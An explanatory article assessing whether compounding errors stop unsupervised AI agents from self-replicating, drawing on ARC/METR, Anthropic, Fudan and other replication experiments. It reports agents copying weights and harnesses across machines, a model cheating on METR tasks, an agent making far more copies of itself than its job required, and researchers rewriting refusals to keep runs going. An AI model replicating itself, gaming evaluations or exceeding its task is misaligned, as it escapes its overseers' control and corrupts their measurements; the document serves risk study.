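# Whether compounding errors protect against unsupervised autonomous replication by AI agents

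## The argument and the threat it addresses

Autonomous replication is the process in which an AI agent sets up working copies of itself on new computers without human help. People who study AI risk worry about it because stopping such an agent would require finding and disabling every copy. Replication is a long task in which the agent has to get hold of a computer, copy everything it needs there, start the copy and keep it running. Language models make mistakes at all of these steps, so some people argue that small errors will compound and stop an unsupervised agent before it finishes. If they are right, the unreliability of AI systems is itself a safeguard. That depends on what the agent must do and what happens after a mistake.

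### Agents, weights and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in a text and produces a continuation of it. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, a file of numbers that must be present wherever the model runs. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested several models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. One of them, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has weights that take up about 119 gigabytes, and it ran on two data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. It is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet.

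By itself, a model only writes text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Many researchers call this "scaffolding". The model and harness together make an agent. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe four agents they built. The harness sent the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the types of action available. The model wrote out any reasoning and then its next action. The harness carried out the action on a computer, added the action and its outcome to the text, and sent the longer text back to the model. This continued until the agent returned an answer or got stuck. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the record of a task exceeded that limit, the harness dropped the earliest actions.

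An agent is unsupervised when no human helps it, corrects it or restarts it. Humans may still work against it. For example, a cloud company might close its account or a security team might hunt for it.

### What the agent would have to do

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides replication into obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it and persisting there. The replication chain is the whole sequence, from a running agent to a working copy elsewhere that can repeat the process.

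Obtaining the weights can be the hardest step if the agent runs on a company's closed model, since it would have to get the file out of the company's servers, or the easiest if the model is open, since the weights are a public download. In a minority of the successful runs that Air and colleagues recorded, the agent downloaded the weights from a public repository, unprompted, instead of copying them from the machine it was running on. Computing power usually costs money, so the agent must earn or steal some and get past a cloud provider's identity checks, or else take over someone else's machine that has enough GPU memory for the model. It must then put the weights, the software that runs them, the harness and a set of instructions on the machine, and check that the copy responds. Persisting means continuing to pay bills, restart after crashes and avoid shutdown. AISI points out that the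 agent would have to complete several such actions in sequence without being detected, and judged at the time that models were unlikely to manage this in real-world conditions.

The 2023 report came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, and introduced a wider term: "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. Kinniment and colleagues call an AI system capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

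- earn an income, whether by legal means such as freelancing or by crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else of value it holds, into additional computing power;
- set up its weights and harness on further machines, and improve itself;
- notice that a plan is not working and try a different one.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escaping from the developer off the list, because they wanted a threshold that would still help bound the risk if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights. They argue that once a system passes the threshold, an assessor has to consider what it might accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

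Adaptation bears directly on compounding errors, because an agent that can recognise a failed strategy and switch to another by definition recovers from at least some of its mistakes. Other definitions are less demanding. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025), for example, defines self-replication as the autonomous deployment of a complete, functional replica (weights, application code and runtime environment) onto other machines or clusters. That definition does not require the agent to earn money or change its plans, so an experiment can demonstrate self-replication and still fall well short of ARA.

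The Center's evaluations team later became METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. According to Air and colleagues, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) defines autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts ARA among the capabilities relevant to a broader worry, loss of control. The report defines this as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Replication alone would not amount to loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as one of several precursors, and distinguishes evidence about these capabilities from evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

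AI companies once tied safeguards directly to the ability to replicate autonomously, but Air and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI have since stopped doing so. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first made this ability a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not require them, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so the ability no longer holds up a release. Preventing replication now depends more on other obstacles, and compounding errors may be one.

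### Copying the weights or copying the text files

An agent can replicate without copying its model. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in early 2026, stores what distinguishes one agent from another, such as its personality and notes, in a few small text files. The model can run on a company's servers, with the agent paying for each request. Such an agent can copy itself by putting its text files on another server, installing the free framework there, and connecting the new instance to a model. The files total tens of kilobytes, less than a millionth of the size of the Qwen3.5 weights, and a cheap server without a GPU is enough.

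An agent that copies text files instead of weights has fewer steps at which it can fail, because it does not have to get weights out of a guarded data centre, find a machine with the right chips or set up the software that serves a large model. But it faces more of its obstacles after the copy exists, because the copy depends on an account with a model provider. Somebody has to pay for that account, and the provider can cut it off, although the agent might then switch to another model. A copy with its own weights runs the model locally and needs no outside provider, so an agent that copies weights faces most of its obstacles before the copy exists.

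A copy can also run on a different model from the original. When Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, which have no access to their own weights, they had the agents install Qwen3.5 on the new machine instead. A difference in skill between the two models would affect whether the copy could make further copies.

### The six premises

The argument that errors protect against replication is easier to find in part than in full. Bengio and colleagues come close to making it in their international assessment of February 2026. They wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They added that loss of control would require a system to combine several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real-world environments, which systems at the time could not do. They did not conclude that this limit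 would last. They cite an estimate that the length of task agents could handle on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Three months later, Air and colleagues gave a doubling time of roughly four months.

To get from observations like these to the claim that errors prevent replication, one needs six premises:

1. The chain is long. A working copy exists only after many separate steps have all succeeded.
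2. Each step can fail. However good the agent is, every step carries some chance of an error that matters.
3. No human repairs failures. Nobody corrects the agent, gives it a missing password or restarts it after a crash.
4. The agent does not repair them itself. It misses its mistakes, or it detects them and cannot put them right.
5. A failed attempt ends the matter. The agent does not get to start again.
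6. A low success rate cannot sustain a growing population. Even if an attempt succeeds now and then, copies disappear faster than new ones appear.

The first two premises are the basis for multiplying the steps' chances of success. Few people would dispute some form of these premises, though the number of steps varies. An agent has fewer steps to complete if it rents its model or if anyone can download its weights. The third premise is true by definition for an unsupervised agent, but it rules out only human help. Another agent, or another copy of the same one, could still restart a crashed copy.

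The argument depends mostly on its fourth and fifth premises, both of which are factual claims that could be false. If the agent can repair its mistakes, an error at one step may only delay it. If it can start again, its overall chance of success depends on how many attempts it gets, as well as its chance per attempt. The number of attempts depends on both the agent's skill and its surroundings. For example, an agent can retry after an installation crashes, losing only some time, but it can't retry after losing its only machine.

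The argument includes the sixth premise because the threat is a population of copies. A single copy that succeeds by luck and soon disappears is only a nuisance, but a population will grow if each copy leaves more than one successor on average, even if most of their attempts fail.

### Blocked, or only slowed

The claim that compounding errors protect against replication has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that errors will prevent any agent of the present kind from establishing a lasting population of copies without human help. The weak version is that errors make replication slower, rarer or easier to notice than it would be without them.

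The strong conclusion requires all six premises to hold with few exceptions. It must also be limited to the claim that errors block replication on the open internet, because Air and colleagues recorded an agent copying itself from machine to machine, with no human intervening after the first prompt, on targets the researchers had deliberately made easy. On the open internet, an agent must first find machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think that finding them is probably the main bottleneck.

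The weak conclusion requires weaker assumptions. If steps sometimes fail and failures take time, an agent will spread more slowly than one that makes no errors, even if it eventually repairs every mistake. How much this delay helps depends on the defenders. Air and colleagues list large file transfers and unusual patterns of GPU use among the signs of a replicating agent, and repeated attempts would presumably produce more of these signs. But large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Each replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for an organisation to detect an intrusion, so a few extra hours would make little difference.

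The two conclusions also support different decisions. A company that accepted the strong one could reasonably leave unsupervised replication out of its safety planning for the time being. The weak one implies only a delay, which someone has to use to prepare.

### Ability and inclination

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensity to use them harmfully, and both from the deployment environment, which includes the access and permissions that people give it. The argument from compounding errors is about capabilities. It concerns whether an agent that tried to replicate would succeed, whatever caused it to try. The agent might be pursuing a goal that its developers never intended, or a person might have launched it on purpose and left it unsupervised. That person could also supply the weights and the first machine, so that some of the steps needed for replication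 would already be done when the agent started.

Experiments show that an agent's ability to replicate can differ greatly from its inclination to do so. Zhang and colleagues asked agents to keep a busy online service fast on a computer cluster where they could add copies of themselves, but did not tell them to replicate. Agents based on Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and on Claude Sonnet 4 both did so in all ten trials. The Qwen agent made 66 copies in total, exceeding the job's requirement every time, while the Claude agent made 20 and never exceeded it. Highly able models may also have no inclination to replicate unprompted. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as scores on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI cautions that a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would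 attempt to.

Refusals can make an agent look less able than it is, because a model that declines a task also fails to complete it. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to test models' ability "rather than their inclination", so when a model refused, a human overseer rewrote the refusal as a statement of willingness and let the run continue. Air and colleagues left refusals out of their success rates. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 12 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse, or 33%. It refused in another 46, and counting those as failures would lower the rate to 15%. The higher figure is the relevant one for the argument from compounding errors, because a refusal is not a mistake that builds up over a chain of steps. Refusal is also a poor barrier in open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can train it away.

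## How errors compound over a long chain of steps

Suppose an agent must complete a chain of n steps and has probability p of completing each one. If success at one step does not change the odds at any other, and a single error ruins the whole chain, then the chance of completing two steps is p × p, and the chance of completing all n is p^n. An agent with a 99% chance of completing each step finishes a 100-step chain about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes about 90% of the time.

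The chance of finishing a long chain is very sensitive to p, the chance of completing each step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to show that an agent can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, while one that succeeds at 99.9% has an even chance of finishing 693. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps, even though the second can manage a chain ten times as long. Compounding therefore makes long chains very hard for a mediocre agent, but a small improvement in per-step reliability can make them feasible.

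The number of steps in a chain depends partly on how they are counted. Installing a program could count as one step or as thirty commands. Counting commands raises both the number of steps, n, and the success rate per step, p, but doesn't change the chance of finishing. That chance improves only if the agent has less to do or gets better at doing it. If renting a model instead of copying weights cut the chain from 100 steps to 20, an agent with a 99% success rate per step would finish 82% of the time instead of 37%.

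### LeCun's argument about language models

The formula is best known as an argument against language models in general. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented it at a debate at New York University in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and includes its earlier output in the input for the next token. LeCun used e for the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The slide, quoted by PPC Land, states the condition "assuming independence of errors". LeCun added in a post that training can reduce e but not eliminate it. The post is reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs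 always err").

If the error rate per token, e, were 1% and any error ruined the answer, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Language models regularly write working programs longer than 1,000 tokens, so either e is far below 1% or a bad token does not always ruin the answer.

Others have responded to both of LeCun's assumptions. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun granted that independence is a strong assumption. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether training might instead make the text drift back towards the truth. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes systems that check their output with a verifier, such as a program that tests each answer. Miranda writes that if a model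 with recoverable errors fits such systems better, the argument is "false as a model of the system we actually run".

Even if LeCun is right that e can never reach zero, this would only guarantee failure on answers of unlimited length. A replication chain is finite, so the agent only needs an error rate low enough for that length. An error in a token also doesn't always make a step fail. An agent may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it acts and can change its mind along the way, and a clumsy command can work as well as an elegant one. The p that matters for replication is therefore the success rate of whole actions, which has to be measured on agents rather than inferred from a token error rate.

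### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of the model that does not require counting steps. It builds on METR's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines as the time humans typically take for tasks that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. To measure it, METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run, and agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

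*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is the half-life. An agent with a horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), so doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success.

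An agent with a 10-hour horizon has a one in sixteen chance, or about 6%, of completing a project that would take a skilled person 40 hours, because the project is four half-lives long. To be more reliable, the agent has to stick to much shorter tasks. Its 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) times its half-life, or 3.2 hours, and its 99% horizon is only about 9 minutes. This is still the p^n model, since dividing the 40 hours into 240 ten-minute steps, each with a 98.85% success rate, also gives about 6%.

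Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the more complicated one Kwa and colleagues had used. The best agent at the time, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. From the 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. This would support the fourth premise of the replication argument, that agents do not repair their own failures.

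People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, that would imply 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but noted that the data pooled people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

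### Current time horizons

Horizons have grown quickly since Ord wrote. By the end of 2025, METR had estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that figure and warns against taking it literally.

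The intervals are so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 were eight hours or longer, and it had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

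Cheating also made the horizon harder to measure in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours according to R&D World. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. The highest is the least useful for judging replication, since a trick that satisfies an automatic scorer would not produce a working copy. The lowest may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

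On 20 November 2026, METR published its newest results, from a suite that includes much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In the half-life model, increasing an agent's horizon from 10 hours to 40 raises its chance of completing the 40-hour project from 6% to 50%. At the reported pace, that increase would take a little over seven months, so any protection that rests on p^n alone can weaken within a year.

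These horizons come mostly from tasks whose results a computer can check. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. In one of the new tests, METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of the replication chain is checkable, because a computer can test whether the software installed and whether the copy responds. Earning money and staying unnoticed are much less checkable, so a horizon from software tasks probably overstates how well an agent would do at them.

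### Whether the failure rate is constant

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026 because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for how long things last before they fail. It adds one number, k, to the half-life model, so that the chance of completing a task of length t becomes 2^(−(t/h)^k). If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in the original model. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

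The value of k makes a large difference away from the 50% point. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, the formula gives:

| Failure rate during the task | Chance on a 40-hour project | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 20% | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |
| Constant (k = 1) | 6% | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 0.4% | 4.7 hours | 36 minutes |

If the failure rate falls during a task, the agent does worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts and better on long ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, where a constant rate would have given about an hour and a half. In OpenAI's own research work, success also falls more slowly with task length than the model predicts. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks needing two to four hours of human work and 35% of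 those needing four to eight. Under the half-life model, doubling the length squares the success rate, which would give 21% for the longer tasks.

A curve like this could arise because tasks differ in difficulty, as Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote, even if an agent does not become more reliable as it works through a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 hours on easy tasks and 2.5 hours on hard ones, and half of all tasks are easy. On 10-hour tasks, it succeeds on 84% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, an average of 45%. On 40-hour tasks, it still completes half of the easy ones but hardly ever completes a hard one, an average of 25%. Extrapolating from the 10-hour average at a single constant failure rate would predict 4%. The failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task.

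Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. Whenever the 80% horizon on a METR-type curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, exactly the same curve can come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from a mixture in which the rate rises within each task. Measuring the curve more precisely would not distinguish these cases.

Repeated runs can show how much tasks differ. Differences between tasks account for the whole curve if an agent always solves some tasks of a given length and never solves the others, and for none of it if the agent is equally likely to solve each one. Zhao applied this idea to tens of thousands of runs that METR had made public, and found no evidence that the failure rate falls within tasks. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the rate rises. This finding was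 less stable in the newer data, and it disappeared for the leading models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

Zhao's conclusions depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, above all that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. A rising rate could mean that errors accumulate as an agent works, or that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for humans. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

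METR reports that an agent based on GPT-5, with a 50% time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon is therefore the length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task picked at random. Replication under given conditions is one particular task, so an agent's real chance at it may be close to zero or close to one, even if the task is as long as the agent's horizon.

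High reliability is even harder to estimate. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long. METR (2026) calculates that measuring 99% horizons properly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. Any claim that agents can or cannot complete thousands of nearly perfect steps in a row is therefore an extrapolation.

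### Unequal steps, linked errors and repairs

The simple model also assumes that all steps are equally hard. When they aren't, using the average success rate overstates the chance of completing the chain. If 99 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time, the average is 99% and p^n gives 37%, but the true chance is about 9%. A replication chain probably has this shape, with the search for a suitable machine as the hard step. That step would then be the main obstacle, and the accumulation of small errors would matter much less. An agent that found a way past it would remove most of the protection.

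Linked errors usually move the result in the other direction. Suppose again that 99% of steps succeed on average, but that the failures cluster in situations the agent handles badly. In nine situations out of ten its success rate is 99.9% per step, and in the tenth it is 90.9%. Over 100 steps it succeeds about 90% of the time in the good situations and almost never in the bad one, which gives 81% overall instead of 37%. The overall rate is higher because clustering leaves more chains with no errors. However, an agent in the bad situation has almost no chance of finishing the chain by luck.

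The assumption that errors are never undone matters most. If an agent repaired nine out of ten of its errors, a 99% success rate per step would effectively become 99.9%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%. Sinha and colleagues assume no repair in their formula but describe the result as illustrative, since models may correct their mistakes.

### Errors that lead to further errors

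Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters, got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by the fifteenth turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free record. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until about the sixty-ninth turn.

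Sinha and colleagues scored each addition separately, regardless of whether the previous total was right, and found that accuracy fell over successive turns. One possible cause was the growing length of the text. Another was that models imitate earlier text, so a record full of mistakes leads to more mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

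When the history contained no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were still nearly perfect on turn 100, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. The models did worse as the researchers put more errors into the history, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long texts better but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning makes no difference to the basic p^n model, in which the first error ends the attempt. It matters when an agent could still recover, because the agent becomes more likely to make another error just when it needs to fix one. Harnesses allow this by keeping an agent's past mistakes in the text that the language model reads. Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in more realistic tests of agents, including one of online shopping.

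Earlier errors had much less effect on reasoning models, which developers have trained, largely by rewarding correct results, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. When the researchers switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Models without reasoning improved when the researchers removed the earlier turns from the text, which a harness could do automatically. Asking these models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

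Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers at once, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. The longest sum that Gemini 2.5 Pro got right at least 80% of the time had 120 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. The p^n formula implies that GPT-5 made about one error in every 9,800 steps. At that rate it would complete a chain of 100 equally simple steps 99% of the time.

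Few of the steps in replication are as simple as looking up a number and adding it, so this is not an estimate of how reliably an agent would copy itself. Resistance to self-conditioning also may not carry over fully. Sinha and colleagues observed that the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the wrong ones did no harm. An agent setting up a copy cannot always ignore its earlier actions, because they have changed the machine it is working on.

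## Passing the parts and failing the whole

Researchers test replication in two ways. In a component test, they ask the agent to do one step of the replication chain on a machine they have prepared, and they score only that step. In an end-to-end test, the agent must complete the whole chain in one run, on machines that its own earlier actions have changed. If errors compound, agents should pass many component tests and still fail end to end. Several experiments since 2023 have shown this pattern. But in others, fairly weak models completed a whole chain while AI companies were reporting that stronger models could not do most of the parts.

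### The first tests

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues chose twelve tasks that they thought were easier than replicating and adapting in the real world. They ran four agents once on each task, three using versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one using Anthropic's Claude.

The simplest tasks included searching a computer's files for a password and looking up an election result on Wikipedia. Others were closer to steps in the replication chain, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing a small language model on a rented server, or making sure the agent would restart after a crash. The two hardest were retraining a language model to handle longer texts and obtaining a real student's university login with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted every message.

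The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the individual steps, but consistently failed to overcome difficulties along the way. They did this badly even though the researchers supplied account details for most tasks, which spared them from having to open accounts with online services, something agents often could not do.

Kinniment and colleagues traced two of the failures step by step. In the deception task, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks. It could delegate work to subagents, each of which started with no record of the earlier steps. When it delegated the research on the student, it left out the student's university, and the subagent researched a different person with the same name. The agent then wrote its message around that person's interests. Its imitation of the university's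 login page was completely unconvincing, so the scoring rules limited the run to partial credit. Finally, the agent failed to put the page online. It ignored the email address it had been given, gave up at one hosting company's security check, and got stuck clicking the wrong item on another company's site.

This failure fits the p^n model poorly, in which a chain usually fails because one step among many goes wrong by chance. The agent made several mistakes that would each have ruined the attempt, and it continued past the first two without noticing them, so a slightly better success rate per step would not have saved it.

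The other failure was on the restart task. The Claude agent wrote a script to restart its harness and scheduled it to run every five minutes. It had guessed where the harness was stored instead of checking, and the guess was wrong. Saving the script produced no error message, so the agent tested it by stopping the harness. The program it stopped was a dummy, because the real harness ran on another machine. Otherwise the agent would have shut itself down, with only a broken script to restart it.

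Training unrelated to replication improved GPT-4's results. The released version, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed three more of the twelve tasks than an earlier version.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) reports the company's tests of what it calls self-proliferation. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests and similar ones by OpenAI. DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0, and OpenAI tested o1 and o3-mini, on sub-tasks that cover the main skills needed for replication, such as installing an open-weight model or an agent. Both companies concluded that their models could do only a few of the key sub-tasks. According to Pan and colleagues, the companies attributed this mainly to weaknesses in creativity, planning,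 problem-solving and persistence. An agent needs these general skills throughout the chain, so a weakness in them would affect many steps at once.

### Anthropic's network of eight machines

Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October 2026, compares the parts and the whole more directly. It examines whether agents could spread across cheap, badly secured devices such as television boxes and smart appliances, carrying model weights with them. Tom's Hardware describes the experiments in detail in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

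In one component test, Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, had to get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, which ranged from small hobbyist boards to data-centre chips. That count does not show how reliably it succeeded. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, the same model initially succeeded 45% of the time in an experiment where later copies could read notes left by earlier ones.

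The end-to-end test used eight cloud machines, each imitating an Android device. An agent had to move from one machine to the next, transfer the necessary files and start a server to run a language model. The researchers left the machines open to anyone on the network, without a password, so breaking in was trivial. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

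Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* states that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the sequence by itself. Models stronger than GLM-5.2 also succeeded, so they must have been closed. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual tasks but could not complete the full process reliably.

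These results fit the argument from compounding errors, but they do not show that accumulated small errors stopped the smaller models. Tom's Hardware writes that the other open-weight models could not complete the sequence "without orchestration from GLM-5.2", which suggests that some could when GLM-5.2 directed them. If so, those models could perform the steps but could not organise them, which required keeping track of which machines were finished, choosing what to do next and noticing when something was missing. GLM-5.2 might also have corrected their mistakes, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

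The researchers also let the smaller models ask a larger model for help, but the smaller models did not make meaningful use of this option. To ask a useful question, an agent has to recognise that it is stuck and describe its situation accurately, so an agent that has lost track of a task may be unable to get help with it.

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself in this experiment. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. On each machine it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Shutting down that server would have cut the spreading agent off from its model, and the installed Llama models were probably not capable of continuing. Tom's Hardware concludes that no model small enough to fit on cheap devices can complete the sequence. Even installing a model could take a small agent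 days on such hardware.

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the result an "upper bound on real-world success" because of the open machines. The bound applies to the models and harness Anthropic tested. A better harness could raise the smaller models' success rate on the same network.

### Whole-chain success at Fudan University

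Nearly two years earlier, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that much weaker models could complete a whole chain. An agent based on Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct made a live, separate copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did so in 90%.

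Pan and colleagues extended the work to 32 models in March 2025. They define self-replication as creating a separate, running copy with the same functionality on a device the agent can access. The agent had to log in to the target machine, install any missing basic software, transfer its weights and harness, and then start the model and the harness. A trial counted as a success only if both were running on the target and responded to requests. The researchers did not tell the agents what steps to take, and nobody intervened during a run.

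Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Success rates rose from 10% to 70% as models grew from 14 billion parameters to 123 billion. Every successful model scored above 39 on LiveBench, a general test of language models. In most cases, the agent first explored the machine to find out how the agent itself was built, then wrote a plan and revised it after meeting obstacles.

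Critics accept that the agents made working copies but question how much this proves. The agent in the 2024 study had to copy files, start programs and check that they responded, which took roughly 30 steps of a kind that language models handle well. The agents did not have to earn money, rent a computer or break into one, so they demonstrated much less than the ability to replicate and adapt that Kinniment and colleagues had defined. All the machines in the 2025 study were containers (isolated environments that behave like separate computers) on one physical server. The samples were also small. If an agent succeeds in five of ten trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

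Pan and colleagues argue that their test was in one respect harder than the companies', because a copy with the same weights and harness can in principle make another copy, while an agent that installs some other open-weight model has not produced anything that can replicate. They also point out that OpenAI and DeepMind did not publish enough detail about their harnesses for anyone to reproduce the results. The Fudan harness, which Pan and colleagues released, required the model to state at every turn what it understood, what was still missing and what it had learned, and then to plan three steps ahead. This makes an agent less likely to lose track of its task, so some of the difference between the Fudan results and the companies' may come from the harness.

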